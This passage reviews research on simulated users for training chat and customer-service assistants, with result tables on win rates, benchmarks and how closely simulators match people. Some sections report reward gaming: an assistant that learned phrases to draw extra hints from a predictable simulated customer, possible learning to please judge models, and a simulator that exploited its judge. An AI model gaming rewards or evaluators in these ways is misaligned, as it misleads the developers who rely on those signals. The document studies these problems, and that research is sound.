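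For the other simulator, they fine-tuned the same model on the users' side of about 269,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. It learned to predict each user message and when the user stopped. During training, its conversations began with a real user's first message, and it wrote the user's later messages.

The assistants all started as the same 3-billion-parameter model. Two judge models scored each conversation of up to five user messages from 0 to 10, and the average was the reward. The judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. One training run used about 96,000 conversations and 600 hours of GPU time. The same number of conversations with people would have cost about $960,000 at the $10 per session that the researchers later paid participants.

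In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better reply and continued from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
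| Trained with role-play, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the one trained with role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant with role-play raised its reward but had no measurable benefit for people. Training it with the fine-tuned simulator had a modest but clear benefit. Because everything else stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the human data used to fine-tune the simulator made the difference.

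Participants often said that the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gave personal replies that took account of what they had said before. It lost comparisons when they wanted something short or in a strict format. They often found that the assistant trained with role-play sounded stiff and used too many bullet points.

The test has some limitations. Each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so each assistant worked from a history that the other had partly written. If one assistant asked a useful question early, both could benefit from the answer, which may have hidden some of the advantage of planning ahead. The test recorded participants' preferences but did not measure whether the finished texts were better. It also used the simplest of three versions of the role-playing simulator.

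### More realistic role-play and larger simulators

Suh and colleagues compared the other versions on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that they had kept out of training. The assistant wrote the last reply in each conversation, and three judge models that had played no part in training checked it against about 11 requirements. In the second version of role-play, the first message came from a real user. The third version added random personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.

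| Training partner | Win rate over the starting assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| The same, with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| The same, with personas and a newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% | 60.7% |
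| Fine-tuned simulator, 14 billion parameters | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, 32 billion parameters | 75.0% | 64.8% |
| Stored conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

A real first message clearly improved role-play. Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, which could be chance. The best 14-billion-parameter version of role-play still lost to the fine-tuned simulator of the same size, 41.5% to 58.5%. The simplest role-play lost by more, 36.1% to 63.9%, so people might also have seen a smaller difference if they had tested the best version.

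A larger model did not significantly improve role-play, even though the 32-billion-parameter model was also from a newer and more capable generation. A more capable model may write more fluently without writing more like a user. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 14 billion parameters also made no significant difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator won 56.8% of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator. People did not test any of these larger versions.

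The advantage over simple role-play was greatest in creative writing and other open-ended work such as editing. In creative writing, the assistant met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The differences in mathematics and programming were not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on solving the problem, which practice with realistic users doesn't teach.

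### Tests with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants with a held-out simulator. They built it by fine-tuning the same base model on later WildChat conversations, in which people mostly talked to newer OpenAI models. The table gives the judges' average scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulators are easier to satisfy.

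| Simulator in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have found the two trained assistants equally good, but tests with the fine-tuned simulators showed a difference of about ten points. In a related comparison, the gap between an assistant trained with role-play and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator widened as conversations went on, because the fine-tuned simulator's later messages were harder to answer well.

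Suh and colleagues propose such tests as a cheap substitute for human trials. The held-out simulator correctly identified the assistant that people preferred, but it also put the assistant trained with role-play about 12 points above the starting assistant, while people saw no difference between those two. The judges used in training also scored this test, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to please them, which changing the simulator can't detect.

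### Stored conversations as a rival method

The last row of the WildBench table suggests that the simulator may not have been necessary. For that run, Suh and colleagues cut real conversations off after each user message and had the assistant write only the next reply, which the same judges scored. This assistant won 49.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator, which is a tie.

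The benchmark favours training on stored conversations, because its test has the same form. It also gives no credit for an early question that helps later in the conversation. When the two assistants held whole conversations with simulators, the one trained with a simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher with each of the five simulators tried. These differences are small, and the scores again came from the judges used in training. Suh and colleagues did not include the assistant trained on stored conversations in the human test.

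Their experiment is therefore better evidence for using real users' messages than for using simulation. Both successful methods relied heavily on these messages, and simple role-play, which used none, gained the least. People had written the messages for their own purposes, so there was no extra labeling cost.

None of the methods used new human preference labels. The judge models supplied the reward in every run, so the results don't show whether a simulator and a judge can replace labellers. A direct test would keep the simulated conversations and compare training on the judges' scores with training on people's verdicts.

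### Exploiting a predictable user

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed an assistant adapting too closely to a simulator even though the reward came from a program, not from the simulator or a judge. Their assistants handle customer requests, such as a change to a business trip, by reading and editing a database, and the program compares the result with the correct final state. To create the tasks, language models write a company's rules, turn them into restrictions that the database enforces, and search for a sequence of permitted actions that reaches a goal. The simulated customer receives a description of the goal but not of the steps.

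In the experiment on exploitation, the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the customer. They changed only the simulator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The simulator nearly always used its most probable wording at 0.1, while its messages varied much more at 1.0.

The assistant trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster than the one trained with the more varied customer. It also kept its high score when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in tests on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, its score on shopping tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second assistant's performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and eventually surpassed the first's.

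Zeng and colleagues think that the first assistant had learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable answers from its customer. This is plausible, but the scores could also result from ordinary overfitting, in which the assistant forgets how to deal with wording that no longer appears in its training. In either case, a developer who watched only the training reward would have chosen the worse assistant. The exact database check did not prevent the problem, because it covers the result and not how much help the customer gave.

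Variety in the simulator's responses worked somewhat like an ensemble of listeners, since a trick that depends on one exact response stops working reliably. Temperature is a crude way to add variety, because every message still comes from the same model. Zeng and colleagues suggest using several models, personas and unexpected interruptions, but did not test these. Personas had a small effect in Suh and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that variety alone may not be enough if none of the simulated users behaves much like a person.

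The choice of simulator also matters for the main result. With the full training method, the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and this test, while many of the competing systems were tested with GPT-4.1. Much of the gain is probably real, because the training used the higher temperature, which still worked in the smaller experiment when GPT-4.1 played the customer. No people took part in either test.

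### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulators resemble people. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Everyone talked to the same assistant, based on GPT-5.2. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators and compared the conversations, the assistant's success and the ratings customers gave afterwards.

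For each feature of behaviour, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) / (m + h),

where m is the simulator's rate and h is people's. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o, which gives a similarity of about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a similarity of about 48. The overall index averages six scores, covering style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the assistant's success rate and the final ratings.

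The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and try another approach when something went wrong. Real participants wrote things like "This is ridiculous" and left the assistant to ask for the details it needed.

These differences made the task easier. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would underestimate how often the assistant fails with people. Training with that simulator would also give the assistant too little practice with impatient customers and missing information.

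Simulators also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18%, but it slightly underestimated how well the assistant had completed the tasks. A reward based on such ratings would leave little room for improvement in the qualities that people found lacking.

The program's check of the database did not match people's judgements either. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. People were not necessarily right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the company's rules, and some tasks in the benchmark contain errors. But an assistant trained only on such a check, as in Zeng and colleagues' method,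 receives little information about how the conversation felt to the customer.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one study and not in another

Four of the 31 simulators were fine-tuned to imitate users or behave more like people, and they scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat users' messages in much the same way as Suh and colleagues' simulator, yet it scored 62.0 and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with these four simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty following detailed instructions.

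Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the apparent contradiction. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a story can say almost anything next. A customer in τ-bench has to stick to particular orders, dates and conditions, and a simulator gets little practice at that from WildChat. Suh and colleagues expected their simulator to struggle with such tasks. Human data from one kind of conversation may therefore be little use for another, and a developer may have to collect new data for each.

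The studies also measured different things. Zhou and colleagues measured how closely simulators resemble people, but did not train an assistant with any of them. Resemblance is only a rough guide to a simulator's value for training. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of resemblance with the quality of the assistants trained with the simulators. Simulators that matched real users in meaning, message length and when they ended the conversation tended to produce better assistants. Similarity in word length or capitalisation was not related to assistant quality. An index that averages many features could therefore rank a less useful simulator above a more useful one.

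The people in τ-bench were also pretending to be customers. They were paid to take part, had no money of their own at stake, and nearly all came from one mostly English-speaking population. Customers with a real problem might be even less patient.

Zhou and colleagues described the differences in a prompt for a GPT-5-mini simulator and tested it on 50 tasks, but this did not remove them. Some features moved closer to people's, others moved further away, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

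### Training simulators to pass for a particular person

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce what a user wrote, but the user could have written many other things. After reading a draft story, a person might ask for a funnier ending or for a new title. If the real user asked for the title, a reward for similarity to that request penalises the equally natural request for a funnier ending.

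Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from the user. A judge model sees some of the user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one of them real. It gives a score s from 1, if it is sure that the real reply is the human one, to 7, if it is sure that the simulator's is. The reward is

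r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, meaning undecided, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The reward is capped there because in early trials the simulator learned to exploit the judge by seeming more human to it than real people did.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator on conversations with chatbots and, separately, on Reddit discussions. In the test, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and tried to tell that user's real reply from a simulator's. They made 600 choices for each simulator on each type of text. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's reply, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 percentage points.

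| Simulator | Chatbot conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
| Also rewarded for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Also rewarded for passing as the user | 57% | 50% |

A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the highest score, 57% for chatbot conversations, means that people found the simulator's replies more convincing than the real ones. By the researchers' own reasoning about the reward, the simulator may be exaggerating what people expect a human to sound like. The plain fine-tuned simulator already scored close to 50% on these conversations, so the new reward's benefit is clearer on Reddit, although a reward for similarity worked about as well there. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had not supplied the reward, was generally better than people at spotting the real reply, so some differences remained that people did not notice.

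The test also covered only one reply at a time. A simulator could write convincing messages and still drop its objections too easily over five turns. People judged the simulator, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not train an assistant with it, so its value as a training partner is unknown.

### Calibrating a simulator before training

Wang, Yuan and colleagues trained assistants with a method they call calibrated interactive reinforcement learning. "Calibrated" here refers to fitting the simulator to examples of how users behave, not to confidence. They fine-tuned the simulator on conversations, froze it, and then trained the assistant in conversation with it. The simulator is given the correct answer, so it can object when the assistant is wrong. The reward depends only on the assistant's final output.

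The experiments covered mathematics tutoring and editing a document with a user. A simulator without fine-tuning tended to accept wrong answers and sometimes gave away the right one. The table gives averages over three runs. The editing score measures how many words and phrases the final document shares with a reference version.

| Training of the assistant | Mathematics accuracy | Editing score |
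|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| Stored conversations | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| Simulator with a prompt only | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% | 34.6 |

For editing, training with the prompted simulator left the assistant worse than no training and made its output much longer. Training with a fine-tuned simulator avoided this decline, but the assistant was hardly better than one trained on stored conversations. For mathematics, both simulators appeared to help. Fine-tuning the simulator added 2.2 points, which is within the variation between runs (the standard deviation was 3.4 points for the prompted simulator).

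Wang, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator on 1,860 mathematics and 16,028 editing conversations in which a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. They present the fine-tuning as a way to match human behaviour. The experiment shows that a small simulator can improve by imitating a larger one, but it does not show that the simulator became more like a person. The researchers also did not test the assistants on people.

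### Keeping the simulator accurate as the assistant changes

Like other frozen listeners, a simulator can become less reliable as the assistant's replies differ more from those in its training data. Suh and colleagues' simulator, for example, had learned only how people responded to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One possible remedy is to start each simulated conversation partway through a real one and let the simulator write only a turn or two, so that its errors have less time to build up. But the assistant then has less opportunity to learn that an early question can help several turns later, which was the main reason for simulating the conversation. Suh and colleagues used a limited form of this remedy by taking the first message from a real user, and they leave the choice of length to future work.

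Another remedy is to fine-tune the simulator again on what people write to the partly trained assistant, although this would bring back some of the expense and delay of human data. Suh and colleagues suggest alternating occasional rounds of human conversations with longer periods of simulation, but they did not test how many rounds an assistant would need.
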